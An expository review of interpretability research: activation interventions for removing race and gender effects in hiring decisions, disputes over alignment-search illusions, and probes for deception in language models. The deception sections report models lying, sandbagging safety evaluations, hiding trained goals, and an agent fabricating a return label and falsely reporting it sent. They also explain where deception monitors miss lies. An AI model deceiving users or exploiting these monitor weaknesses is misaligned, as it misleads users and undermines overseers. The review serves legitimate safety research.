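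The results weaken the common argument that a network doesn't use a feature if intervening along a probe's direction leaves the output unchanged. The network may still use the feature, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. But the results don't show that ridge probes generally find what a network uses. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by its intervention loss, so the ridge probe had some help from causal data, and too large a penalty made it worse again. They tested only one large model, and their theory covers probes that predict numbers, whereas probes for race or deception are usually classifiers.

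### Removing race and gender from hiring and admission decisions

Karvonen and Marks used interventions on activations to reduce the racial and gender gaps they had found in hiring decisions. For race, they averaged a model's activations over short synthetic scenarios about Black people and over similar ones about white people. They took the difference between the averages and adjusted it for how much each activation varies. They found a direction for gender in the same way. For each direction u, they then changed the activations at every layer and token to

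h′ = h − (u·h − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The edit gives every applicant the same value along u. Simply setting that value to zero worked on some models but left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers.

Before the edit, the racial gap in interview rates reached 11 percentage points in one of the four open models. After it, gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from synthetic scenarios, but they also worked on real résumés in which only membership in a university's alumni network suggested the candidate's race. This supports the claim that the models inferred race from the university, but not conclusively, because a direction based on names may also include other things names suggest, such as social class.

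The models' written reasoning could not replace this test. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

The edit also had side effects. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. On the prompts that had produced gaps, one model, Gemma-3 12B, raised its average acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but this increase seems too large for that explanation. The edit moves everyone to a midpoint between the groups, so acceptance rates should rise for some groups and fall for others, and the average should change much less than it did. The edit probably changed something besides race and gender.

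*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) used alignment search instead. The researchers gave Gemma 2B, a small language model, invented university and job applications in which only the name suggested race. For each task, they found a 500-dimensional subspace of the model's 2,048-dimensional activations with an interchange accuracy of about 85%. They then either replaced each applicant's activations in that subspace with the average over all races or deleted them.

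The bias score is the standard deviation of each applicant's yes-or-no decisions across white, Black, Latino and Asian names, multiplied by 100 and averaged over applicants. It ranges from 0 to 50.

| Change to the activations | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: Black and white acceptance | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: Black and white acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 50% and 62% | 8.6 | 62% and 70% |
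| Average over races | 5.8 | 63% and 58% | 5.3 | 68% and 66% |
| Delete the race directions | 2.6 | 64% and 62% | 0 | 0% and 0% |
| Delete 500 random dimensions | 0 | 0% and 0% | 0 | 0% and 0% |

Deleting random dimensions gave a perfect bias score because the model rejected everyone. In hiring, deleting the race directions had the same result. The deletion had broken the model, but a researcher who looked only at the bias score could conclude that the model had been using race and that the deletion had fixed this. Averaging gives better evidence because acceptance rates stayed close to normal.

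The directions didn't always transfer to other prompts. The admissions directions reduced bias in hiring from 7.3 to 2.7. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions information as a list instead of a sentence, averaging cut acceptance rates from about 40% to 5% or less. When the application stated the applicant's race, averaging reduced bias, but averaging all the activations at that layer worked about as well. Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred better, perhaps because they used larger models and changed only one direction each for race and gender. A successful intervention on one kind of prompt is limited evidence about others.

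An internal quantity can also affect decisions and differ by group without causing an obvious gap in those decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction that tracks expertise in several language models, and moving activations along it changed hiring rates. Values along this direction differed by race and gender even where hiring decisions did not directly show a difference. Something else in the models may offset these differences, as in the retailer's disguised advertising, or they may be too small to push many candidates across the hiring threshold.

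### When the output does not change

A network can use a feature and still give the same output after an intervention, because it may hold the information in more than one place. Suppose a lending network stores group membership in two activations, a and b, and computes

S = 2Z − max(a, b)

Both activations, a and b, are 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else. Setting only one of them to 0 changes no score, because the other still triggers the penalty. Setting both to 0 raises the score of everyone in group 1 by one point. A researcher who tested the activations one at a time would conclude that the network used neither.

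Language models can also compensate during the intervention itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites research on backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when a researcher removes another component. Intervening on several components at once can help, but a large network has too many combinations to try them all. An erasure that stops linear probes from recovering a property may also leave a nonlinear trace that later layers can read. In the X-ray study, a more flexible probe still recovered race after the erasure.

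A null result is most convincing when the same intervention is known to work on something else. If swapping activations along a direction for expertise changes hiring decisions and swapping them along a direction for race at the same layer does not, the method can at least detect an effect at that layer, though the network could still represent race along a different direction.

### When the output changes for the wrong reason

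An intervention on one feature can change the output by damaging another feature correlated with it. In the original lending network, erasing what predicts group membership would close the approval gap only because it would also erase income. In a larger network, a researcher can check for such damage by probing for other features, as Harding proposes, and by testing whether the network can still do unrelated tasks.

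Makelov and colleagues describe a less obvious problem, in which a swap works by a route that the network never normally uses. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three activations, and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first activation equals x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second is 0 for every input, although changing it would affect the output. The third also equals x and carries it to the output.

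Suppose the researcher now swaps the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two activations, from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5, just as it would if the researcher had swapped the third activation. The swap gets the information about x from the first activation but changes the output through the second, which is zero on every real input.

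They found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a language model, when it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary". They used alignment search to find a direction that records which name comes first, once in a single MLP layer and once in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above that the wrong name is more likely.

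| Activations swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Swapping the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, so the layer probably doesn't pass on the order of the names in normal use. Alignment search also found a stronger direction there after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed all of these checks.

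In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of alignment search, object to calling this an illusion. They see it as an ordinary fact about how networks spread information over many activations. They also argue that removing the ignored part of a direction is a bad test, because it would reject the third activation in the toy network, even though everyone agrees that activation carries x. The removal leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along it changes the output only from 1 to 1.8.

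This calculation assumes that the remainder keeps its shorter length. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the output 5, but rescaling the remainder of the suspect direction does the same. So the test cannot separate the two directions in the toy network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since describing the same activations along different axes would exchange the roles of the two directions. They think it is meaningful in GPT-2, where exchanging the roles would require axes that mix activations from different components.

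Wu and colleagues also doubt that the direction in the MLP layer was worth explaining. Only 4.2% of the swaps along it changed which name the model preferred, compared with 74.8% in the residual stream. A change in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a 50% reduction in preference, although the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one decision, so three components with effects of this size could reverse it. Both points are reasonable, and a study can easily report both how often the preferred name changes and how much the preference shrinks.

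The dispute affects what "use" means. The suspect direction in the toy network meets the definition given at the start, because it tracks x and changing it changes the output. But a claim that a network uses race in its decisions is about real applications. If an effect passes through an activation that no real application produces, it is evidence only of what the network could do. Taking values from real inputs, as Emneby and colleagues did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Makelov and colleagues' swaps also took values from real inputs, and values that are each normal can still form an abnormal combination.

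Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every learned direction with a training-free swap of all the activations at the same point. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. This happens often with alignment search. On a film review task, for example, the learned direction just before the output moved the answers of six small models 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as replacing the entire input did.

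Most of this excess comes from the training objective. Alignment search usually rewards a swap for making the target answer as likely as possible, so training favors parts of the activations whose effects the rest would normally cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, across 14 models, most of the excess disappeared when they instead rewarded the search for matching the effect of replacing the whole input. With the usual objective, the search also found effects at points in the network where swapping all the activations had no significant effect.

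A part's effect can be real even when it is larger than the effect of the whole. Suppose a bank's network computes S = 2Z − G, and a researcher replaces its activations for an average member of group 0 with those for an average member of group 1. Replacing Z alone raises the score by 1, replacing G alone lowers it by 1, and replacing both changes nothing. The penalty on group 1 is real, even though the total effect is zero. The MLP layer in GPT-2 might likewise contain two real effects that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possibility but find it implausible, because they expect to find such a pair in every MLP layer between a component that passes on a feature and the one that receives it.

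## Probes for deceptive intent

Nobody has a record of what a language model intended, so researchers who train deception probes have to label something else, and that choice limits what the probe can show.

### What the training labels measure

Researchers fit deception probes in the same way as probes for race. The labels come from several kinds of example, most of which von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, describe:

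| Training examples | What the label records | What else may differ between the two classes |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | Whether the statement is true | How likely the model finds the statement |
| The same statement after an honest or a deceptive instruction | Which instruction came first | The wording of the instruction |
| Characters with a reason to lie or to tell the truth | Whether the reply was deceptive | The scenario |
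| "Did you lie?", asked after an honest or a deceptive answer | Whether the earlier answer was a lie | The instruction that produced the answer |
| Replies that repeat or contradict a fact in the prompt | Whether the reply contradicts the fact | Whether the reply matches the prompt's wording |

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known results in 2025. They trained their main probe on the second kind of example, so it learned to detect which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe's input usually ended before the word that would make the statement true or false, as in "The blue whale is the".

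Although trained on simple facts, the probe also worked on much more complicated deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on such tests. But the probe sometimes gave high scores to completely honest responses. According to Gupta and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill's team acknowledged that their probes can respond to the topic of deception.

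### Do instruction pairs capture intent?

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues that deception probes detect deceptive intent. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on the language model Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71%. The researchers infer that the probes detect intent because new facts change only the content of a statement, whereas new instructions change the kind of deceptive intent.

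The design makes it unlikely that the probes learned to recognise false statements, because both classes contain the same truncated text. But the results are equally consistent with probes that detect the instruction itself. A model that has just read "Pretend you are a deceptive person" will probably have different activations whether or not it goes on to deceive anyone. It doesn't do so during probe training, because the researchers write the statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that similar probes could distinguish the two instructions even when the inserted response didn't answer the question.

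The same study also argues that different kinds of deception need different probes. On ten test sets, the standard pair of instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test set from 16 specialised pairs, such as those about bluffing or concealment, raised the average to 0.797.

Some of that last gain is luck, because the researchers chose each winning probe after seeing the scores. The probe that scored best on one half of a test set also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The researchers also generated examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them. Specialised probes therefore seem to help, though not reliably.

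One of the standard probe's mistakes is hard to explain if the probe detects deceptive intent. A model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes, and the probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

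### Honest text that sets off the probes

Gupta and colleagues tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on responses that look deceptive but aren't meant to mislead anyone. One probe was trained on pairs of instructions and the other on role-play.

| Task given to the model | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", or reciting a line as an actor | 87% to 100% |
| Answering as a medieval peasant | 4% for the instruction probe, 96% for the role-play probe |
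| Answering as an alien, or paraphrasing or translating a lie | Below 36% |

An actor who rehearses the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week" isn't deceiving anyone, so an alarm from either probe doesn't by itself show an intention to deceive. It is less clear what the probes do detect. If they detected falsehood, that would explain the alarms for sarcasm and wrong answers, but translating a liar's excuse should then have set them off more often. The result for aliens is hard to interpret because some of their answers were true, such as that Russia is the largest country.

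The tests may also put the instruction probe at some disadvantage, because it was trained on truncated statements but tested on whole responses. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these probes and conditions.

### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

A probe trained on true and false statements can be ambiguous too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows this with a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Each prompt assigns new letters to the two answers, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting a particular letter.

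With an ally, the truth and the expected answer are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could therefore be tracking either one, which the paper calls perfect aliasing. With a rival, the truth and the expected answer are opposites, so for any probe

AUC for the expected answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

The experiment rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs, and an AUC of 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 for the truth. The truth was therefore still decodable, and the first probe's low AUC doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it or had stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training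 examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't show how much separating the two labels helped.

This is the same problem as training a probe for race when every Black patient had one scanner and every white patient had another. Testing the probe on more conversations with allies wouldn't solve it. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfectly accurate with allies, but their AUCs for the truth with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986.

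The probe trained on both kinds of conversation might only have been detecting a copy of the value stated in the prompt. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. Probes reached an AUC of 1.000 by layer 4 when the value was stated. When the model had to work it out, they did no better than chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. This delay suggests that the probe wasn't just detecting a word copied from the prompt.

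Other studies have also found AUCs far below 0.5. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on direct fabrications, then tested them on cases where a model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Nearly all their AUCs were between 0.12 and 0.19, and they conclude that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way from a direct fabrication. Alternatively, the probes may partly track whether the model's training favours an answer. Safety training favours denying dangerous knowledge, so such a probe would score the lie as honest and the admission as deceptive.

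### Four things a probe might detect

Several different properties could produce a high score on a deception test. To tell them apart, a researcher needs cases in which they disagree.

| What the probe might detect | A case that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|
| The statement is false | The model makes an honest mistake |
| The prompt asks for deception | The model tells the truth despite the instruction, or lies without one |
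| The model believes that its statement is false | Two models make the same statement, but only one believes it |
| The model chose the lie for its effect on the listener | The lie stops being useful, but the facts and instructions stay the same |

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes detect falsehood or the prompt that elicits it. They had models answer factual questions normally and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight earlier probes distinguished true from false answers with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed a role prompt. When the researchers put true and false answers after the same role prompt, the AUC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 for Goldowsky-Dill's instruction probe and from 0.901 to 0.328 for a "Did you lie?" probe. A probe that detected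 only falsehood should have done about equally well on both versions.

They then tested whether the probes' scores track obedience rather than truth. The model had to put its answer to a question such as "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the researchers supplied either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, or "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. Seven of the eight probes had AUCs below 0.5, so they tended to score the wrong answer in the right format as more truthful. The eighth did well on this test but had an AUC of 0 on another, in which the model played a character who privately held a false belief.

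A new probe passed all these tests. Its training data included questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so truth was no longer correlated with obedience or with the more likely answer. But von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model normally answers correctly. Every false answer therefore contradicted the model's normal answer, so the tests can't show whether the probe detects falsehood or a conflict with the model's beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the related concern that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

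In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far that a probe can track belief. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, mostly ones in which the model either repeated or contradicted a fact established earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on two models that denied having a particular hidden goal. One had that goal from its training, so its denials were lies, while the other was telling the truth. The probe distinguished the two sets of denials with an AUC of 0.995, although the transcripts had the same structure. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

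The two models could differ in other ways that affect the probe, so it is reassuring that the probes could also distinguish transcripts about a model's real hidden goal from transcripts about other goals, with an AUC of up to 0.997. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that the probes in the earlier study *Did you lie?* (2026) failed this kind of test. Their own probes learned from more varied examples and combined activations from many layers and tokens. They call their target "knowing falsehoods" and say they don't aim to detect deceptive intent.

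Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to distinguish lies from mistakes by training one small model to give wrong answers after a trigger word and another to always give the same wrong answers. The first model had also learned the right answers. Its activations were spread over more directions when it gave the wrong ones, which Nyoma attributes to a conflict with the right answers. But only the first model's prompts contained the trigger, so the trigger may have caused some of the difference.

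Uninstructed lies help separate deception from an instruction to deceive. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to tell with lies it told because the scenario gave it a reason to. Probes trained on the uninstructed lies were 98% accurate on the instructed ones, and the best probe trained on instructed lies was 89% accurate on the uninstructed ones. This is evidence that the two kinds of lie share something that doesn't depend on the instruction, although another language model labeled the uninstructed lies.

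A plan to deceive is the hardest to test for. Smith and colleagues note that a feature active whenever a model deceives might still be a side effect of the deception and not a cause. They also observed in 2025 that models carrying out complicated deceptions usually state their intent in their written reasoning. *The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for the sentence in such reasoning where the model commits to deceiving. In one example, a model playing an investment adviser wavers between the client's interests and its own commission, then chooses the option with the higher commission.

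A probe for a plan should respond at about that sentence, before the model gives the client misleading advice. It should stop responding if the researcher removes the commission, because the model then has no reason to mislead. In Luikham's study, probes trained and tested at the end of the prompt had an AUC of only 0.604 for the uninstructed lies. The model may not have had a plan yet, or it may have represented one in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

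### Changing the activations

Interventions can show whether a direction affects deception, but the effect may still come from the instruction to deceive. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions falsely. Setting the outputs of 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads to zero reduced its rate of false answers to about the rate of ordinary mistakes.

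They also found that, just before the model replies, it draws on the subject of the question at around layer 10 and on words such as "lie" at around layers 11 and 12. Blocking either connection interfered with lying. These experiments are good evidence that the components matter for lying on request. But some of the components may only pass on the request, in which case disabling them would be much like deleting the word "lie" from the prompt.

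Luikham's interventions are more informative because they also affected lies that nobody had requested. He calculated the average difference in activations between instructed deception and honesty, then subtracted it while the model responded to scenarios with no such instruction. A judge model scored how much relevant information each response left out, from 0 to 100, and the average fell from 49.7 to 17.4. Adding the difference instead raised the average to 75.5. This increase is weaker evidence about the model's own deception, since adding the difference may be equivalent to instructing the model to deceive.

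Luikham also tested the fabrication direction on the few responses in which the model had made something up. Subtracting this direction made 97% of them honest, but random directions of the same size made 35% of them honest, so a study without this control would have exaggerated how specific the effect was.

The best directions for changing deception weren't the best for detecting it. Luikham's most effective directions came from the end of the prompt, where probes for uninstructed lies performed close to chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* found a similar mismatch in a model instructed to deceive rivals. When the true value was 1, adding different amounts of the direction that best predicted the truth moved the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 37% and 52%. The direction learned from allies alone, which predicted the truth less well, moved that share between 16% and 93%. In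 Nyoma's study, adding a deception direction to an honest response produced incoherent text, and subtracting it from a lie never produced the truth in eight attempts.

### How a high AUC can go with few detections

A probe that detects the right thing may still miss most deception at the threshold someone would use in practice. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on everyday tasks with some pressure to mislead the user, such as a tool that fails or an order from an authority. In one task, a model had to forward a return label but couldn't read the file. It wrote its own "label", sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable return label.

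Another language model compared each report with a log of what had actually happened, and judged whether the report was misleading. The rate of deception ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues then trained probes on these judgements and tested them on runs by Gemini models:

| What the probe had to detect | AUC | Found at 1% false alarms | Found at 2% | Found at 5% |
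|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 0.979 | 19% | 57% | 100% |
| False claims, omissions or evasive wording | 0.943 | 18% | 36% | 74% |

The probe for false claims found only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs at the strictest threshold. This is compatible with an AUC of 0.979 because the AUC compares every deceptive run with every honest one, while a strict threshold depends on the few honest runs with the highest scores. If 6 of 295 honest runs scored higher than every deceptive run and the other 289 scored lower, the AUC would be 289/295, or about 0.98. But a threshold that flagged no more than 1% of the honest runs could flag only 2 of those 6, so it would be above the score of every deceptive run and catch none of them.

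Strict thresholds matter because deception may be rare. If 100 of 100,000 runs are deceptive, and a probe catches 19% of them while flagging 1% of the honest ones, it produces 19 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The AgentDecept table lists false-alarm rates per conversation turn but detection rates per run, so this calculation can't use them directly.

The share of lies a probe catches can also be misleading on its own. In one of Moustafa and colleagues' tests, a probe caught 76% of the lies, but its AUC was only 0.31. For both numbers to be true, it must also have flagged at least 59% of the honest answers.

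AgentDecept also shows that a high AUC proves little about intent. Its labels record whether a report was misleading, not why. Zhang and colleagues ran the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, which hadn't written any of the reports, and trained the probes on its activations. The probes therefore can't have detected a belief or plan inside Gemini that left no trace in the text. They may still be useful for finding false reports, but their success isn't evidence about Gemini's intentions, just as the photograph network's success wasn't evidence that training for diagnosis had taught a network to recognise race.

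### Comparing alarms across models

A developer who runs a deception probe on several models might compare how often its alarms are correct for each model. This is an outcome test, and infra-marginality affects it just as it affects outcome tests of police searches. Suppose the probe's scores are calibrated, so that 60% of answers that score 0.6 are deceptive, and the developer investigates every answer that scores above 0.5. If all the flagged answers from one model score 0.9 and all those from another score 0.6, the hit rates are 90% and 60%. The developer has applied the same standard to both models, but the second model's lies are harder to distinguish from its honest answers.

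The developer couldn't detect a difference in standards from the hit rates either. Raising the first model's threshold to 0.8 would flag the same answers and leave the hit rates at 90% and 60%. To compare standards, the developer has to look at answers that score close to each threshold, and this example has none.

Another problem is that raw probe scores usually aren't calibrated for every model, so the same score can imply different chances of deception. Suppose a probe catches half of the deceptive runs and flags 2% of the honest ones, whichever model it monitors. At AgentDecept's rates of deception, 89% of the alarms would be correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which deceived in 24.8% of runs, but only 31% for GPT-6 Astra, which deceived in 1.7%. If honest runs have the same score distribution in both models, and deceptive runs do too, a given score implies a lower chance of deception for GPT-6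 Astra, and using the same cutoff for both would mean investigating it on weaker evidence.

The developer could fix this by calibrating the scores separately for each model, but that requires knowing which runs were deceptive. The developer can tell from logs whether a report was false or left something out. A score calibrated against the logs is therefore the probability that a report is misleading, not the probability that the model intended to mislead.

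## Checking the methods on networks whose workings are known

Researchers can't look up whether a probe or an intervention is right about an ordinary network, so they also test their methods on networks whose workings they know in advance. They use null networks, which lack the mechanism in question, to measure how often a method gives a false positive, and networks trained to follow a known rule to measure how often it misses a real mechanism. Tan and colleagues' surrogates passed such tests on published police scores, but in Emneby and colleagues' toy transformer, the most accurate probe found directions that barely affected the output.

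### Probes on random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model. The researchers replaced its trained weights with random numbers, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. A probe trained on these averages distinguished positive sentences from negative ones better than chance, although the randomized network had learned nothing.

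This is probably because a random network still gives each word its own list of numbers. The average of these lists over a sentence then depends on which words it contains, and the probe can learn that words like "awful" go with negative reviews. The probe learns about sentiment from its labels and the text.

The paper proposes a test that compares a trained network with random ones instead of with guessing:

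1. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and record a score, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Give the network random weights, run the whole analysis again, including the training of a new probe, and record the new score.
3. Repeat the second step until there are scores from B random networks.
4. Count the random networks that scored at least as well as the trained one. Call this number k.

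p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were no different from the random ones, the chance of getting p ≤ 5% would be at most 5%. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is 4.8% for 20 networks and 1% for 100. With 100, the result is significant at the 5% level only if at most four random networks match the trained one.

The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe, each time with 100 random networks:

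| What the probe predicts | Trained network against guessing | Trained network against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | Better at every layer | No significant difference at any layer |
| Parts of speech | Better at every layer | Significantly better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Much better | Significantly better by the final layers |

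BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. Averaging over a sentence may discard what the later layers add, and the trained network's advantage over the random one did grow in those layers. But a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited BERT's training for accuracy that a network with random weights almost matches.

Beating a random network is a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes. Stricter null networks keep more of the original network. For the place names, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the random layers reduced this to about 38% by the final layer. The test therefore measured what the trained layers contributed beyond the embeddings. Other options are to randomise a single block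 of layers or to use a copy of the network from partway through training.

The null also has to suit the method. The paper suggests rotating a layer's activations at random, which takes little compute and could test a claim about individual neurons. This would be useless for an ordinary linear probe, because training would rotate the probe's weights to match and the accuracy would stay the same.

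Even a strict null tests only whether training contributed to the probe's score. A network that learned to compute a feature but does not use it would still pass.

### Interventions that succeed on random networks

Interventions can also give false alarms, as Makelov and colleagues' alignment search did in a GPT-2 layer with random weights. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a more flexible search can make this problem much worse.

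An alignment map is a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. One coordinate might stand for a step in a proposed algorithm, such as "the first two items match". The researcher swaps that coordinate between two inputs, converts the result back into activations, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Distributed alignment search normally allows only linear maps, which amount to rotations.

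Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, some map fits any algorithm perfectly to any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that every output is reachable from each layer. A flexible enough map can then use that information to compute the algorithm's output after the swap and set activations that produce it. The fit can therefore be perfect because the map runs the algorithm, even if the network does not.

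The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. So Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on real networks. One task was to compare two pairs of items and answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did, and no otherwise. On a small network with random weights, more than 80% of swaps gave the answer that the proposed algorithm predicted.

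Another task was the one with Mary and John, in which a language model has to name the person who receives something. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open language models. Flexible maps scored 100% on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but one flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage of the model's training. Linear maps scored close to 100% only on the fully trained model, so they distinguished a network that could do the task from one that couldn't.

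The researchers computed all these scores on test cases they had not used to fit the maps, so testing on new cases doesn't remove the problem. But flexible maps didn't fit every algorithm. For an algorithm that first copies one of the items, the score stayed at about 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map still being too small.

Allowing only linear maps avoids most of these false alarms but would miss any feature that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be, and compare the problem to the older argument about how large a probe should be. A researcher can at least fit the same kind of map to random networks and report both scores.

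### Features that take up unequal space

Networks trained on artificial tasks allow the opposite check, because the researcher knows which features the outputs depend on. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave a small network 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and trained it to produce two outputs. The easy output was a copy of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, including on new cases.

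To measure how strongly the network represented each feature, the researchers predicted the activations in the last hidden layer from the feature's value and calculated the share of the variation this explained. This is the reverse of probing. The easy feature explained far more of the variation than the hard one, although each fully determined one output. When they plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most, the points formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature, so the plot gave no sign that the network also computed the hard one.

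Both features affected the output. Moving the activations along either feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a much smaller change. A small share of the variation is therefore poor evidence that a feature has little effect. For the same reason, the absence of visible racial clusters in Glocker and colleagues' X-ray network was weak evidence about whether race affected its output.

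Lampinen and colleagues found that details of training also mattered. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Features present in only 10% of the training cases accounted for less of the variation than equally difficult features present in half of them. In a transformer that reported several features in sequence, the features it reported earlier generally accounted for more of the variation.

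The pattern has exceptions. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Dropout, a common training technique, could also slightly favour the feature that was harder to learn. These exceptions rule out a standard correction to the measurements.

The easy feature also shows why null networks matter. Before any training, a linear probe could read it from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy, and after training the output did depend on the feature. So a trained network may use a feature even if a probe does no better on it than on a random network.

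### Recovering planted decision rules

Larger trials plant a rule in a language model and measure how well each method recovers it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, each with its own rule for deciding whether to buy a car, choose a film or break a safety policy. Each decision depends on one to four of ten listed fields, such as a car's colour or horsepower.

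A third of the models were trained to give only an answer, a third to add a true explanation, and a third to add a false explanation based on irrelevant fields. These differences matter because examining a model's internals adds little if the model will state its rule when asked.

Another language model received ten of a model's decisions, with or without the results of one method, and proposed a rule. Zhong and colleagues then checked how well the rule predicted 90 further decisions. They also calculated a field score, which combines the share of named fields that were relevant with the share of relevant fields that were named.

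| Information besides the ten decisions | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, true explanations | Accuracy, false explanations | Field score, no explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| The model's reply to "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
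| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

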